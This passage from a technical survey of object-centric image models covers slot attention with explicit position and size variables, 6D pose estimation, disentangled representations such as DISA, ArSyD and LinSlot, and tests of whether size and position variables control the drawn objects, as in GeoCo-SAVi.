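Here, size means the spread of a slot's attention rather than the object's width. If a slot attends evenly to an upright square with 12-pixel sides, its horizontal size is about 3.5 pixels. For a disc of the same width, it is 3 pixels. Turning the square changes its bounding box but not its spread. The spread also depends on distance, so a nearby car has a larger size than an identical car further away.

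In AIR, the encoder has to learn to output an object's position. Here, the formula gives the right position only if the slot attends to the right part of the image. If the slot covers half a car, p is the centre of that half. The method needs neither labels nor 3D models.

### How much relative coordinates help

Biza and colleagues mostly tested how well the slots separated objects, not how accurate p and s were. Their main metric, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), measures how well the model and the true masks agree on which pairs of object pixels belong together. A perfect match scores 100, and random grouping scores about 0.

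Biza and colleagues first tested relative positions on images of simple geometric shapes against a black background. The model with relative positions needed only a quarter to half as many training images to match ordinary Slot Attention, even though both also trained on shifted copies of the images and Biza and colleagues had chosen settings that favoured the ordinary version. Shifting an image moves all its objects together, so it doesn't teach a model that each object can move separately.

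They also trained both models with shapes only in the left part of the image, then tested them on shapes anywhere. The version with relative positions again did better. The VAEs in Montero and colleagues' experiments failed at a similar task, but they had to redraw the shapes, whereas this test measured how well a model separated them.

On CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with textured objects and backgrounds, relative positions and sizes raised the FG-ARI from 54.5 to 78.8 with a four-layer encoder, but only from 91.3 to 92.9 with a 34-layer encoder. A better encoder can therefore provide much of the same benefit.

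The larger encoder also weakens the separation between position and appearance. Convolutional networks often add a border of zeros around the image, and a deep network can use this border to infer a feature's position. Absolute position can then enter the appearance vector through the features, even though the model has replaced the coordinates.

The most realistic test used Waymo Open, a set of videos from cameras on self-driving cars. The models received single colour frames, without depth or motion. Over ten runs, ordinary Slot Attention averaged an FG-ARI of 27.6 (standard deviation 12.7), and the version with relative positions and sizes averaged 39.8 (standard deviation 5.3). The improvement was large, but individual runs varied a lot. Biza and colleagues point out that the models often assigned slots to buildings, trees and traffic signs, while the score counted only cars and pedestrians.

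Using relative coordinates only in the decoder gave an average of 32.4 on Waymo Open. This suggests that relative coordinates help both the encoder find objects and the decoder draw them. On CLEVRTex, the decoder-only version separated objects as well as the full version but redrew them less accurately.

The assumption behind relative coordinates also has to suit what the model predicts. When the decoder had to predict depth instead of colour, the average was 40.6 with or without relative positions. A car's colour stays much the same as it drives away, but its depth changes, so the decoder needs the car's position. Adding absolute coordinates raised the average to 45.2, although this result varied considerably between runs.

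Akan extends the approach to real videos. A slot model with explicit positions and sizes processes each frame, a second network combines the slots over time, and a diffusion model generates the video from them. A user can then remove, replace or add objects by editing the slots.

### Rotation is harder to compute

Biza and colleagues also tried to give each slot a rotation. They based it on the direction in which the slot's attention was most spread out, which is usually horizontal for a car and vertical for a pedestrian. They limited the rotation to 45 degrees so that the model wouldn't turn objects upside down.

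This can't work for our square, because an evenly covered square has the same spread in every direction, whatever its angle, so the calculation finds no preferred axis. The table shows the average FG-ARI with and without rotation, with standard deviations across runs. CLEVR contains plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, while MultiShapeNet contains more varied objects, such as chairs.

| Dataset | Position and size | Position, size and rotation |
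|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 98.0 ± 0.9 |
| CLEVRTex, larger encoder | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 93.3 ± 0.7 |
| MultiShapeNet, all images | 69.8 ± 1.1 | 77.7 ± 5.5 |
| MultiShapeNet, only images with four objects | 86.5 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 6.4 |
| Waymo Open | 39.8 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 8.4 |

Rotation helped on one version of MultiShapeNet and hurt on the other, made little difference on CLEVRTex, and made the Waymo result worse. Biza and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of symmetric objects and complicated scenes. Two-dimensional rotation also doesn't match how objects turn in three dimensions. When a car turns a corner, the camera captures a different side of it, not a rotated version of the same image.

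### Detectors trained on labelled objects

When the training data includes each object's true position, the position variable can be an output trained to match it. *Neural Scene De-rendering* (Wu, Tenenbaum and Kohli, 2017) recovers a structured description of a scene from its image, the reverse of what a graphics program does. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) builds on this work to answer questions about images.

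Their system first runs Mask R-CNN, an object detector that outlines each object and classifies properties such as its colour, material and shape. The system discards detections with a score below 0.9. A second network takes each remaining object's outline and the whole image, and outputs the object's pose and 3D coordinates. The system collects these properties in a table with one row per object. Another network translates the question into a short program, such as "find the large cylinder, find the closest object, report its shape", and ordinary computer code runs this program on the table.

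Yi and colleagues trained the two vision networks on 4,000 rendered images with object outlines and true values for every property. They generated these images with CLEVR's software because the original CLEVR images came without outlines. The complete system answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly. The table for each image took less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 for methods that store the image or its features.

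In scenes from the video game Minecraft, the same design gave each object an 18-number code. Twelve numbers encoded its category, two its position on the ground, and four the direction it faced. Most wrong answers came from objects largely hidden behind others.

Supervision did not ensure that the networks learned each property separately. In one experiment, all the cubes in the training images were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all the cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. When Yi and colleagues swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, because the vision network had learned to recognise shape by colour even though the shape labels were correct. Adding a separate shape network that received only greyscale images raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4%.

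*3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics* (2018) applies a similar division to street scenes. Its system detects cars and vans and infers a 3D shape and pose for each, but stores colour and texture in a learned code. In *Image-based 3D Object Reconstruction* (2019), Han, Laga and Bennamoun describe a method in which one network reconstructs an object's shape in a standard orientation and another estimates its pose. They warn that photographs with matching 3D models are very expensive to obtain, which helps explain why so much training uses rendered images.

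### Estimating pose in real images

Recent pose estimators work on photographs of cluttered scenes. A 6D pose gives an object's position and orientation relative to the camera, using three numbers for each. The object's size comes from its 3D model and isn't part of the pose.

*BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public competition. The main test covers seven datasets of real images with 132 objects, many of them partly hidden. Participants could train their systems on images of other objects, including over two million synthetic images from the organisers. They then received 3D models of the test objects and had up to five minutes per object to prepare their systems on a single graphics processor.

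The main score, average recall, is the share of objects whose estimated pose is close enough to the true one, averaged over stricter and looser limits and three ways of measuring the error. All three measures allow for symmetry, so a plain cube's pose counts as correct even if it is off by exactly a quarter turn. This avoids the problem with labels in AIR's comparison.

The table shows some of the results for objects that were not in the systems' training data. The times come from the participants' own computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

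| System | Input | Average recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeZeV2.1 | Colour and depth | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Co-op, five candidate poses | Colour and depth | 77.1 | 6.9 |
| Co-op, one candidate pose | Colour and depth | 75.9 | 0.8 |
| Co-op, five candidate poses | Colour only | 68.2 | 3.9 |

FreeZeV2.1 had the highest score among systems not trained on the test objects. It first outlines possible objects in the image, then compares visual and geometric features in each outline with features on the surface of the 3D model. It estimates a pose from the matches, then refines it using depth measurements. The best system trained on the test objects, GPose2023, scored 85.6 and took 2.7 seconds per image. Training on the objects therefore added only a few points, but it saved a lot of time.

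Removing depth had a larger effect, lowering Co-op's score with five candidate poses by almost nine points. A single colour image doesn't measure distance directly, so the results that use depth rely on information that most photographs don't contain.

In this test, the systems were also told which objects were in each image. Finding them is harder. On a separate test of drawing bounding boxes, the best system for unseen objects had an average precision of 52.0, against 79.8 for the best system trained on the objects. A pose estimator can't help with an object that the detector has missed, and Nguyen and colleagues call detection the main bottleneck for estimating the pose of unseen objects.

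The competition also included newer datasets with images from headsets and outdoor scenes. The best system on these, a combination of the methods GigaPose and GenFlow, had an average precision of 31.2 for 6D pose, compared with 50.4 on the older datasets. Another part of the competition replaced the 3D models with short videos of each object. Nobody entered a 6D pose estimator for it, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the limited time and the extra work of developing such methods.

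## What the designer must know in advance, and designs that need less

The leading pose estimators in the BOP Challenge need a 3D model of every object. AIR's basic version and Invariant Slot Attention need no such model, but their designers still decided before training that every object has a position and a size. The case against deciding this in advance has four steps:

1. In a design with named variables, the designer fixes each variable's role before training.
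2. The list of roles therefore comes from the designer, not from the images.
3. Images vary in ways that nobody listed.
4. The network therefore loses the unlisted variation or has to store it in the appearance vector.

Unlisted variation is easy to find. AIR, for example, leaves our square's tilt to the appearance vector. The reasoning step in Yi and colleagues' question-answering system has no appearance vector. It uses only a table of listed properties, which omits details such as a scratch on a cylinder. Unlisted variation can also distort a listed property, a problem the four steps don't cover. Suppose an upright square with 12-pixel sides casts a shadow that extends 6 pixels to its right. A bounding-box model may treat the square and shadow as one object, with a width of 18 pixels and a centre 3 pixels too far to the right.

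The argument is weaker against a design with an appearance vector. In AIR, a small VAE produces that vector, so the tilt is handled much like any factor in an ordinary VAE. A network without a list of named variables can lose properties too. A β-VAE, for example, can drop factors that change few pixels. Named variables do more harm when they don't suit the objects, or when the designer is wrong about which values are common.

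One reply is that assuming position and size requires little prior knowledge, because anything visible occupies some part of the image. A designer can give a mug a position without knowing anything about mugs, whereas a variable for the angle of its handle would be useless for a ball. Majellaro and colleagues take a similar view of position, scale, shape and texture, which they call "core properties of objects". The background is an exception, since it has no position or size of its own. Jiang and Ahn give it only an appearance and hold its other variables constant.

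### Spheres, squares and smoke

The reply works less well for orientation. A plain sphere has a position and a size, but it looks the same in every orientation. If a VAE has a named variable for the sphere's angle, that variable becomes passive, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who reads only the mean would conclude that the sphere is at 0 degrees. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* avoids the problem by leaving orientation out of its tests on CLEVR, whose spheres and cylinders look the same when turned about the vertical axis.

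For a square, 30 and 120 degrees give the same image, and the cosine and sine of four times the angle give both the same code. Other shapes need a different multiplier:

| Shape | Smallest turn that restores the image | Multiplier | Code at 30° | Code at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | full turn | 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| Ellipse | half turn | 2 | (0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, −0.87) |
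| Square | quarter turn | 4 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| Disc | any turn | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The designer therefore has to know the object's shape to choose the right code for its angle, just as a reader has to know the shape to interpret the code.

Smoke has no sharp edge, so its measured size depends on the brightness cut-off. Suppose the brightness of a puff of smoke follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A box around everything brighter than half the peak is about 12 pixels wide, while one around everything brighter than a tenth of the peak is about 21 pixels wide. Both boxes have the same centre, so position is still well defined. If wind draws the smoke out to one side, the centre also depends on the cut-off. Measuring size as the spread of a slot's attention avoids a sharp cut-off, but the result still depends on how much attention the faint edge receives.

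A designer needs to know less in advance to specify position than to specify size or orientation. Size needs a convention, which can be somewhat arbitrary for objects without clear edges, and orientation requires knowing each object's symmetry.

### When pose depends on shape

Wen, Li and colleagues (2021) encountered the symmetry problem in *DISP6D* when building one network to estimate the orientation of many different objects. Their encoder turns an image of an object into a shape code and a pose code, each with 128 numbers, and a decoder redraws the image from both codes. To find the orientation, the system compares the pose code with a codebook of pose codes for thousands of known rotations and picks the closest match.

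Different objects can't share one codebook. The left and right views of a cup with a handle need different pose codes, but a plain bottle looks the same from both sides, so its two views need the same code.

DISP6D therefore generates a separate codebook for each object from its shape code. Let a be a processed version of the shape code and h a processed description of the rotation. The network combines them as

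cₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ aᵢ hⱼ

and a further small network turns c into the pose code. W is a learned block of 128 × 128 × 128 weights. Every product contains one number from the shape and one from the rotation, so the same rotation can have a large effect on the code for a cup and almost none on the code for a bottle.

Wen and colleagues trained the network on computer-drawn images of 1,085 objects, then tested it on real images of bottles, bowls, cameras, cans, laptops and mugs. The network received no category labels, but training used each object's identity and rotation. The table shows the average precision when the estimated rotation had to be within a given number of degrees of the true rotation.

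| How the network generated the codebook | 5° | 10° | 20° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rotation alone | 4.7 | 15.7 | 36.9 | 72.4 |
| From shape and rotation, joined end to end | 7.5 | 27.3 | 61.8 | 84.3 |
| From shape and rotation, multiplied as above | 9.1 | 30.9 | 64.4 | 84.3 |

Leaving out the shape code roughly halved precision at 10 degrees. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the drop, because the rotation-only version had more trainable weights than W.

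In all three versions, the encoder kept shape and pose in separate codes. The experiment therefore shows that one set of pose codes can't work for objects with different symmetries, not that separate storage is harmful. Part of the loss may also come from the encoder, because training pulls its pose codes towards the generated ones, which can't fit every object without the shape code.

Generating the codebook from the shape adds a source of error, since the network first has to recognise the shape. When a mug's handle is out of view, the mug looks much like a can or a bowl, yet it needs a pose code with a different symmetry. Wen and colleagues think this is why one network for all six categories did worse than a separate network for each.

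The system works without category labels, but it needs another network to find and crop the object. In this test, it also needed a depth image to estimate the object's distance and size.

### A wrong prior

A designer can choose suitable properties and still be wrong about which values are common. Jiang and Ahn argue that a model with named variables can't correct this mistake. The reason is visible in their formula for an object's column, 64 × sigmoid(z), where the prior for z is a bell curve.

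Suppose the objects in the training images are spread evenly over the 64 columns, so about 6% of them lie in the leftmost four. The fixed formula places an object at column 4 when z is about −2.71, and the prior produces a value that low or lower only about 0.3% of the time. New scenes generated by drawing z from the prior will therefore have almost no objects near the edge. Training can't change the formula to correct this, but an ordinary VAE's decoder can learn to draw column 4 at z = −1.53, below which 6% of the bell curve lies.

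The mistake does much less harm when the model infers an object's position in an existing image than when it generates a scene. A mean of −2.71 adds 3.7 nats to the KL penalty compared with a mean of 0, but a misplaced object usually increases the reconstruction error by far more, so the encoder can still learn the right position. The wrong prior can still matter when an image leaves the position uncertain.

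A designer could fix this example with a better formula, but relations between objects are harder to anticipate. Jiang and Ahn made a dataset called MNIST-4, in which each image has one handwritten digit in each quadrant. The top-left digit is between 0 and 6, and the digits increase by one clockwise. Their positions mirror each other across the centre lines. Suppose a model has learned which seven digits occur in each quadrant, but picks each quadrant's digit independently. Only one image in 7³, or 343, would have the right sequence, before we check the positions.

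### Generative Neurosymbolic Machines

Jiang and Ahn's solution, Generative Neurosymbolic Machines (GNM), has two layers of latent variables. The top layer is a distributed code for the whole scene. A network turns this code into a small grid (for example, 4 by 4) in which each cell can describe one object. Each cell has named variables for the object's presence, bounding box and depth, plus an appearance vector. The decoder draws each object from its cell and adds a background.

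With g for the scene code and s for the grid, the probability of an image x is

p(x) = ∫ p(x|s) p(s|g) p(g) dg ds

A bounding-box model with a fixed prior draws the objects' positions independently, whereas GNM first draws a scene code g, and p(s|g) then determines which positions and appearances are likely together. The named variables keep their meaning, but training determines how their values depend on each other.

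A single bell curve for g may be too simple for complicated scenes, so GNM builds the grid's features in four steps, each depending on the earlier ones. An extra layer at each step lets distant parts of the grid affect each other.

Jiang and Ahn tested the model by generating 250 images with each system and checking by hand whether the scenes followed the dataset's rules. MNIST-10 has ten digits per image and more complicated rules. In Arrow Room, an arrow must point at whichever of three other objects has a unique shape. ConvDRAW is a VAE that draws an image in several steps, and GENESIS divides a scene into parts without named positions.

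| Model | MNIST-4 | MNIST-10 | Arrow Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 98.4% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| ConvDRAW, eight steps | 60.4% | 0% | 42.0% |
| ConvDRAW, four steps | 4.8% | 0% | 17.6% |
| GENESIS | 29.6% | 0% | 9.2% |
| VAE | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |

Named variables alone don't explain GNM's lead. When Jiang and Ahn replaced its step-by-step prior with a single bell curve, accuracy on MNIST-10 fell from 82.4% to 9.6%. On Arrow Room it fell to 78.4%, below the 84.4% that a ConvDRAW model reached with the extra layer but no named variables. The same model reached only 10.4% on MNIST-10, so the best results needed both the named variables and the flexible prior. Raising β also helped the other models. With β = 10, ConvDRAW followed the rules of MNIST-10 about as often as GNM did with β = 1, although it assigned a much lower probability to real images.

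The comparison shows that GNM can learn relations between objects. It doesn't measure how much harm a wrong prior causes, because it doesn't include a bounding-box model with a fixed prior.

The two layers also allow different kinds of edits. In Arrow Room, changing an object's named position moves only that object, while changing the scene code can move and turn the arrow together so that it keeps pointing at the right object. GNM's designer no longer has to know how objects are arranged, but still has to choose which of their properties get a variable.

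### Four designs that ask for different information

Some newer designs have a longer list of properties, while others leave more of the list to training. Majellaro and colleagues call their design DISA, and *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* introduces ArSyD. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* combines properties differently from ArSyD. In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) try to discover an object's properties inside its slot. The table shows what each design needs.

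| Design | What the designer fixes | Supervision | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISA | texture, shape, position and size for each object | none | Tetrominoes, Multi-dSprites, CLEVR6, CLEVRTex |
| ArSyD | the number of factors, and the number of values for each | pairs of images, with the changed factors known | dSprites, CLEVR, CelebA |
| Soft tensor products | the number of factors, and the size of a shared set of value vectors | pairs of images, with the changed factor known | Cars3D, 3D Shapes, MPI3D |
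| LinSlot | the number of blocks per object, and the number of concepts per block | none | CLEVR-Easy, CLEVR-Hard, CLEVR-Tex |

DISA and LinSlot also need the number of slots set in advance, which limits how many objects they can represent separately. Most of the test images are computer-generated. The exceptions are CelebA's photographs, used only in a preliminary test of ArSyD judged by eye, and possibly MPI3D, which has both real and simulated versions.

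### Separating shape from texture

DISA keeps the object position and size used in Invariant Slot Attention and splits the remaining appearance vector into a shape part and a texture part, where texture includes colour and material. Majellaro and colleagues use three methods to keep shape and texture separate.

The shape encoder receives a filtered image that shows only local changes in brightness. A plain red square and a plain blue one both become outlines, so most of the colour information disappears. A separate encoder receives the original image and produces the texture part.

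One decoder draws the object's mask from the shape part alone, while another draws its surface from both parts, because the surface has to fit the mask. Finally, a penalty discourages unnecessary differences between the codes of different objects. If two red objects have slightly different texture codes only because their shapes differ, the penalty pulls the codes together.

To test the separation, Majellaro and colleagues trained small networks to predict an object's properties from the correct part of the code and from the wrong one. On Tetrominoes and Multi-dSprites, which contain simple flat shapes, predictions from the correct part were nearly perfect, and those from the wrong part were no better than guessing. On CLEVR6, colour stayed in the texture part, but some information about shape and material leaked into the wrong parts. Shape and texture also leaked on CLEVRTex, where predictions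 from the correct parts were also less accurate.

The filter may explain some of this leakage, because both texture, such as a zebra's stripes, and shape, such as the bars of a fence, produce strong edges. Majellaro and colleagues likewise suggest that complex textures cause leakage and a stronger filter might help.

The extra structure did not generally make objects harder to find. Compared with the DISA paper's own runs of Invariant Slot Attention, DISA raised FG-ARI from 71.0 to 90.5 on Multi-dSprites, from 93.9 to 97.0 on CLEVR6 and from 71.3 to 79.2 on CLEVRTex. On Tetrominoes, the score fell from 99.3 to 94.4. Each score is an average of three runs.

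### A whole vector for each property

*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* takes its method from vector-symbolic architectures, which represent symbols by long, fixed, mostly random vectors. Each property has such a vector, and so does each value. A red square has the code

O = Colour ⊛ Red + Shape ⊛ Square

The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

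(a ⊛ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ

When k − j falls below the first position, counting continues from the end of the vector.

We can work through this with vectors of only four numbers:

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Colour | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Shape | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Blue | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Square | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

With these simple vectors, binding a value to Colour moves its numbers one place to the right, and binding it to Shape moves them two places. Numbers that leave the right end return on the left.

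Colour ⊛ Red = (−1, 1, 1, 1)

Shape ⊛ Square = (−1, −1, 1, 1)

O = (−2, 0, 2, 2)

Every number in O depends on both the colour and the shape. To recover the colour, we move O back one place, which gives (0, 2, 2, −2). We then multiply this by each candidate colour, number by number, and add up the products. The total is 6 for Red and −2 for Blue, so Red is the better match. The recovered vector is not exactly Red because it still contains a displaced copy of Square.

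In ArSyD, the vectors have 1,024 random numbers instead of four. Two such vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 or −0.03, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The unwanted copies therefore interfere much less.

This code is symbolic in that each property has its own vector, but it is also distributed, because no single number in O stands for colour or shape. Unlike Jiang and Ahn's x-coordinate, the vector for Colour starts as random numbers, and the training pairs link it to colour.

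ArSyD trains on pairs of images that differ in one property, and each pair is labelled with that property. For every property, the encoder produces a value vector by mixing the fixed vectors for that property's possible values. If the images differ in colour, ArSyD exchanges their colour vectors, binds and adds all the vectors again, and redraws both images. Each redrawn image should match the other original. This trains the encoder to put colour, and nothing else, in the colour vectors.

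On dSprites, ArSyD's redrawn shapes overlapped the originals by 98.4%, compared with 96.4% for a β-VAE and 97.1% for FactorVAE. ArSyD has an advantage in this comparison because the other two don't use information about which factor changed. On CLEVR, ArSyD did better than the β-VAE on a new measure of compactness (1.88 against 2.74) but slightly worse on a new measure of modularity (1.10 against 0.99), where lower is better for both. The researchers introduced these measures because the usual scores measure how properties are encoded in single numbers. The new measures use classifiers to detect changes in the redrawn images, so classifier errors affect the results.

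The researchers trained ArSyD without images that had a square in the right half, as Montero and colleagues had done with VAEs. ArSyD redrew such a square correctly in a published example, but the researchers give no separate score for these images.

Symmetry again caused problems when the researchers transferred the square's angle to an ellipse. Angle and shape were still strongly linked, which they attribute to the shapes' different symmetries. On CLEVR, changing an object's coordinates also gave poor reconstructions.

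ArSyD's designer must specify in advance how many properties it represents, and real images have no obvious number. The researchers give the example of a face, which we can describe by the shape of its nose or, in more detail, by the angles along the nose's outline.

### Tensor products

Tensor products can recover a value exactly from a sum like O, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. Suppose the vector for Colour is (1, 1) and the one for Shape is (1, −1), while Red is (1, 2) and Square is (3, 1). We bind a value to a property by multiplying each number in one vector by each number in the other:

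```
Red and Colour    Square and Shape    Sum

[1  1]            [3  −3]             [4  −2]
[2  2]            [1  −1]             [3   1]
```

To recover the colour, we average the two numbers in each row of the sum, which gives (1, 2), exactly the vector for Red. Half the difference between the two numbers in each row gives (3, 1), the vector for Square. The drawback is size, since even two-number vectors need a four-number code.

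The soft version only requires the encoder to produce something close to an exact sum of this kind. The network extracts an approximate value for each property, replaces it with the nearest vector from a learned set, and draws the image from the exact sum. Like ArSyD, it trains on pairs of images that differ in one known property.

On MPI3D, the new method reached a DCI score of 0.828, while the best compared method that also used pairs reached 0.355. VCT, which uses no labels, scored 0.475. On Cars3D, the new method led with 0.863 to 0.664. On 3D Shapes it came second, with 0.926 against 0.963, although the paper claims better results on all three datasets.

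The tensor-product paper attributes its results partly to spreading each property over the whole code. Making the code less distributed lowered the MPI3D score from 0.828 to 0.704, but that version's scores varied by 0.135 between runs. Forcing the encoder to match the exact form lowered the score more, to 0.598. These results are better evidence for the flexible form than for distribution alone.

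### Discovering properties inside a slot

Block-slot methods divide the code for each object into blocks, each intended to represent one property. The designer chooses the number of blocks, and training determines what they represent, so this is neural disentanglement within a slot. SysBinder, an earlier block-slot method, finds objects and fills their blocks at the same time, while LinSlot finds the objects first.

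Gandhi and colleagues assume that an object's slot is roughly a sum of contributions from its properties:

slot ≈ f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₃(position) + b

Here b is a constant vector. If this holds, changing red to blue adds the same vector to a cube's slot as to a sphere's. The test used pairs of objects that differed in one property. On CLEVR-Easy, with ordinary Slot Attention, two estimates of the same change had a cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.22 for changes in different properties. On MOVi-C, which shows objects against natural backgrounds, a different slot method gave only 0.22 and 0.10. Slots are therefore partly additive, and less clearly so in more realistic scenes.

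LinSlot first trains a slot model to find objects. A second attention step then makes the blocks compete for different parts of the information in each slot. LinSlot expresses each block as a mixture of learned concept vectors, which might stand for red, green and blue, and adds the blocks' contributions to rebuild the slot.

Gandhi and colleagues prove that the images can determine the blocks, up to their order and a shift, under several conditions:

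- The slots are already known, and each is a sum of contributions from its blocks plus random noise.
- Each contribution depends on its block through a function made of linear pieces.
- The blocks are independent, and the values in each follow a mixture of bell curves, one for each concept.
- The blocks together have no more numbers than the slot.
- No block has as many concepts as two other blocks have when multiplied together.

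The last condition rules out ambiguity about which properties a block represents. If there are six colours, two shapes and three materials, a block with six concepts could represent either the six colours or the six combinations of shape and material.

The published settings don't meet the condition on size. On CLEVR-Easy, each slot has 192 numbers, but its eight blocks have 192 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. On CLEVR-Hard, the 16 blocks have 3,072 in total. The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks in the experiments.

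LinSlot had higher disentanglement and completeness scores than SysBinder on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, and was about level with the best method on CLEVR-Tex. In one comparison of training methods, it scored 0.97 for disentanglement, 0.73 for completeness and 0.96 for informativeness when it was trained to find objects first. Training everything at once lowered disentanglement to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60. Completeness may be lower than the other scores because there are more blocks than properties. For example, LinSlot uses eight blocks on CLEVR-Easy for colour, shape and position, so one property can occupy several.

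LinSlot doesn't need a list of properties, but after training someone still has to find out which block holds which property. Gandhi and colleagues swapped blocks between two objects and checked which property changed in the redrawn image. LinSlot also has no separate variables for the background, lighting or style. If a lamp moves and changes the shading of every object, no single variable records the change.

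## Whether a variable labelled size or position means what it says

A designer can name a variable "size" before training, but the name only records what the designer intends the variable to represent. Invariant Slot Attention calculates each object's size from the spread of a slot's attention, and its decoder receives this size together with the appearance vector. If the appearance vector also encodes the object's size, the decoder can learn to rely on that vector to draw the object at the right size and make little use of the size variable.

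We can check such a variable with three tests:

- Match: its value agrees with the property in the scene.
- Control: changing it changes that property by the requested amount, and changes nothing else.
- Consistency: the same value means the same thing for every object.

A variable can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a position variable is always 3 pixels too far to the right. It fails the match test, but changing it can still move the object correctly, and a reader who knows about the error can subtract it. If the error is 3 pixels for squares and zero for discs, the reader has to know the shape to correct it, so the variable is not consistent. A size variable that the decoder ignores fails the control test, even though it can still match the scene perfectly.

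### A size command with almost no effect

*GeoCo-SAVi* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests much like these on Invariant Slot Attention, trained on Obj3D, which has 64-by-64-pixel images of moving coloured solids. The researchers multiplied one object's size variable by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5, left everything else unchanged, and measured the object's radius in the redrawn image. Radius here is the root-mean-square distance of the object's pixels from their centre, which is about 4.9 pixels for an upright square with 12-pixel sides.

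They summarised the response with a slope β:

log(radius) = β × log(requested factor) + constant

A perfect size command has a slope of 1. Invariant Slot Attention had a slope of 0.094, so a request for 1.5 times the size enlarged the radius by only about 4% (1.5 to the power 0.094 is 1.04). A request for half the size shrank it by about 6%.

Another score compares the pixels the edited object covers with those it should cover. Invariant Slot Attention scored 62.8% on size edits, compared with 62.5% for leaving every object unchanged.

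Position commands worked much better. When Huang and colleagues asked for a move of 6 pixels, the average error was 0.8 pixels. The position variable itself was less accurate. Its value was 3.2 pixels from the object's centre on average, but the decoder drew the object only 1.3 pixels from that centre, apparently because it had learned to correct much of the variable's error.

This is why good reconstruction didn't reveal the fault. During training, the decoder always receives an object's position, size and appearance together, and the loss measures only the error in the resulting image, so the effect of changing one of them alone is never tested. The model's reconstructions scored 44.1 decibels (dB), a typical error of about 0.6% of the brightness range. GeoCo-SAVi, which Huang and colleagues designed to fix the fault, scored 44.2 dB, although its size slope was 1.03.

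### Practising edits during training

An earlier model, SlotAug, is trained to edit images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation*, shifted, resized or recoloured whole images and gave the model the matching command, such as "4 pixels right". A small network turns the command into a vector, which the model adds to every slot. The decoder must then reproduce the altered image. Because the decoder draws each slot separately, a user can later apply the command to a single object.

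Enlarging an image about its centre also moves the objects in it. If our square is at column 20 and the centre is at column 32, enlarging the image 1.5 times moves the square to column 14, so the resizing command has to include a move of 6 pixels to the left. SlotAug calculates this move from the object's position, which it estimates from attention. If the estimate is wrong, the model is trained on a slightly wrong command.

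At first, repeated edits damaged the objects. After a few moves up and down, an object's colour began to change, so the edits did not control position alone. Kim and colleagues added training with a "stay" command and a penalty for failing to restore the slot when an edit was reversed. These additions cut the average change in the slot after eight round trips from 50.8 to 0.25, on the paper's own scale.

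A round trip can't show whether a command has the right strength, though. If a command to enlarge an object by 50% enlarges it by only 25%, and the reverse command undoes exactly that change, the object still returns to its original size. Huang and colleagues found a similar response, with a slope of 0.54, when they retrained SlotAug on Obj3D.

SlotAug also needs a way to alter the property in an image. Shifting or recolouring an object is easy, but no simple image operation turns a cube into a sphere. Kim and colleagues suggest that labelled data could supply commands for changing shape. They also point out that a size command has the same vector whatever the object's current colour or position, which may limit its precision.

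### How GeoCo-SAVi ties the variables to the drawing

GeoCo-SAVi keeps the explicit position and size of Invariant Slot Attention but changes the decoder and the training. An ordinary convolution calculates each point of the drawing from neighbours a fixed number of pixels away. If the object should become twice as large, the same filter covers only half as much of its width, so the result need not be an enlarged copy. GeoCo-SAVi spaces the filter's points in proportion to the object's size s:

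spacing = (s / reference size) × 1 pixel

With a reference size of 0.2, the points are 1 pixel apart for an object of size 0.2 and 2 pixels apart for one of size 0.4. Each layer can also scale the spacing by a learned factor, which is the same for every object. Points that fall between pixels take a blend of the nearest values.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in an ideal image without pixels or edges, changing a slot's position or size variable moves or resizes its mask scores exactly. In a real image this is only approximate, partly because slots compete for pixels. The proof also covers only the effect of changing these variables. The same size value, 0.2, could still produce a large object with a mug's appearance vector and a small one with a ball's.

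To improve the match, a second loss pulls the centre of each drawn object towards its position variable. This loss holds the variable fixed, so it moves the drawing instead. Another loss discourages slots from attending to the same region.

For consistency, GeoCo-SAVi practises appearance swaps. It combines one object's position and size with another object's appearance and draws the result. No original image shows this combination, so the loss sets three targets instead:

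- the drawn object's centre should be at the first object's position
- its radius should equal the first object's radius
- its compactness, which is area divided by radius squared, should equal the second object's compactness

Suppose the first object is an upright square with 12-pixel sides, whose squared radius is 24, and the second is a bar measuring 24 by 6 pixels. The bar has an area of 144 and a squared radius of 51, so its compactness is about 2.8. In the square's place, it should have an area of 2.8 × 24, or about 68 pixels, which makes it roughly 16.5 by 4.1 pixels with the same proportions. The square has about twice the area of this smaller bar, but both have the same "size" because the word now means radius.

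The table compares the three models on Obj3D. The version of SlotAug that Huang and colleagues trained also has position and size variables, although its edits still go through commands. Obj3D has no official object masks, so they found the objects' true centres from colour and motion.

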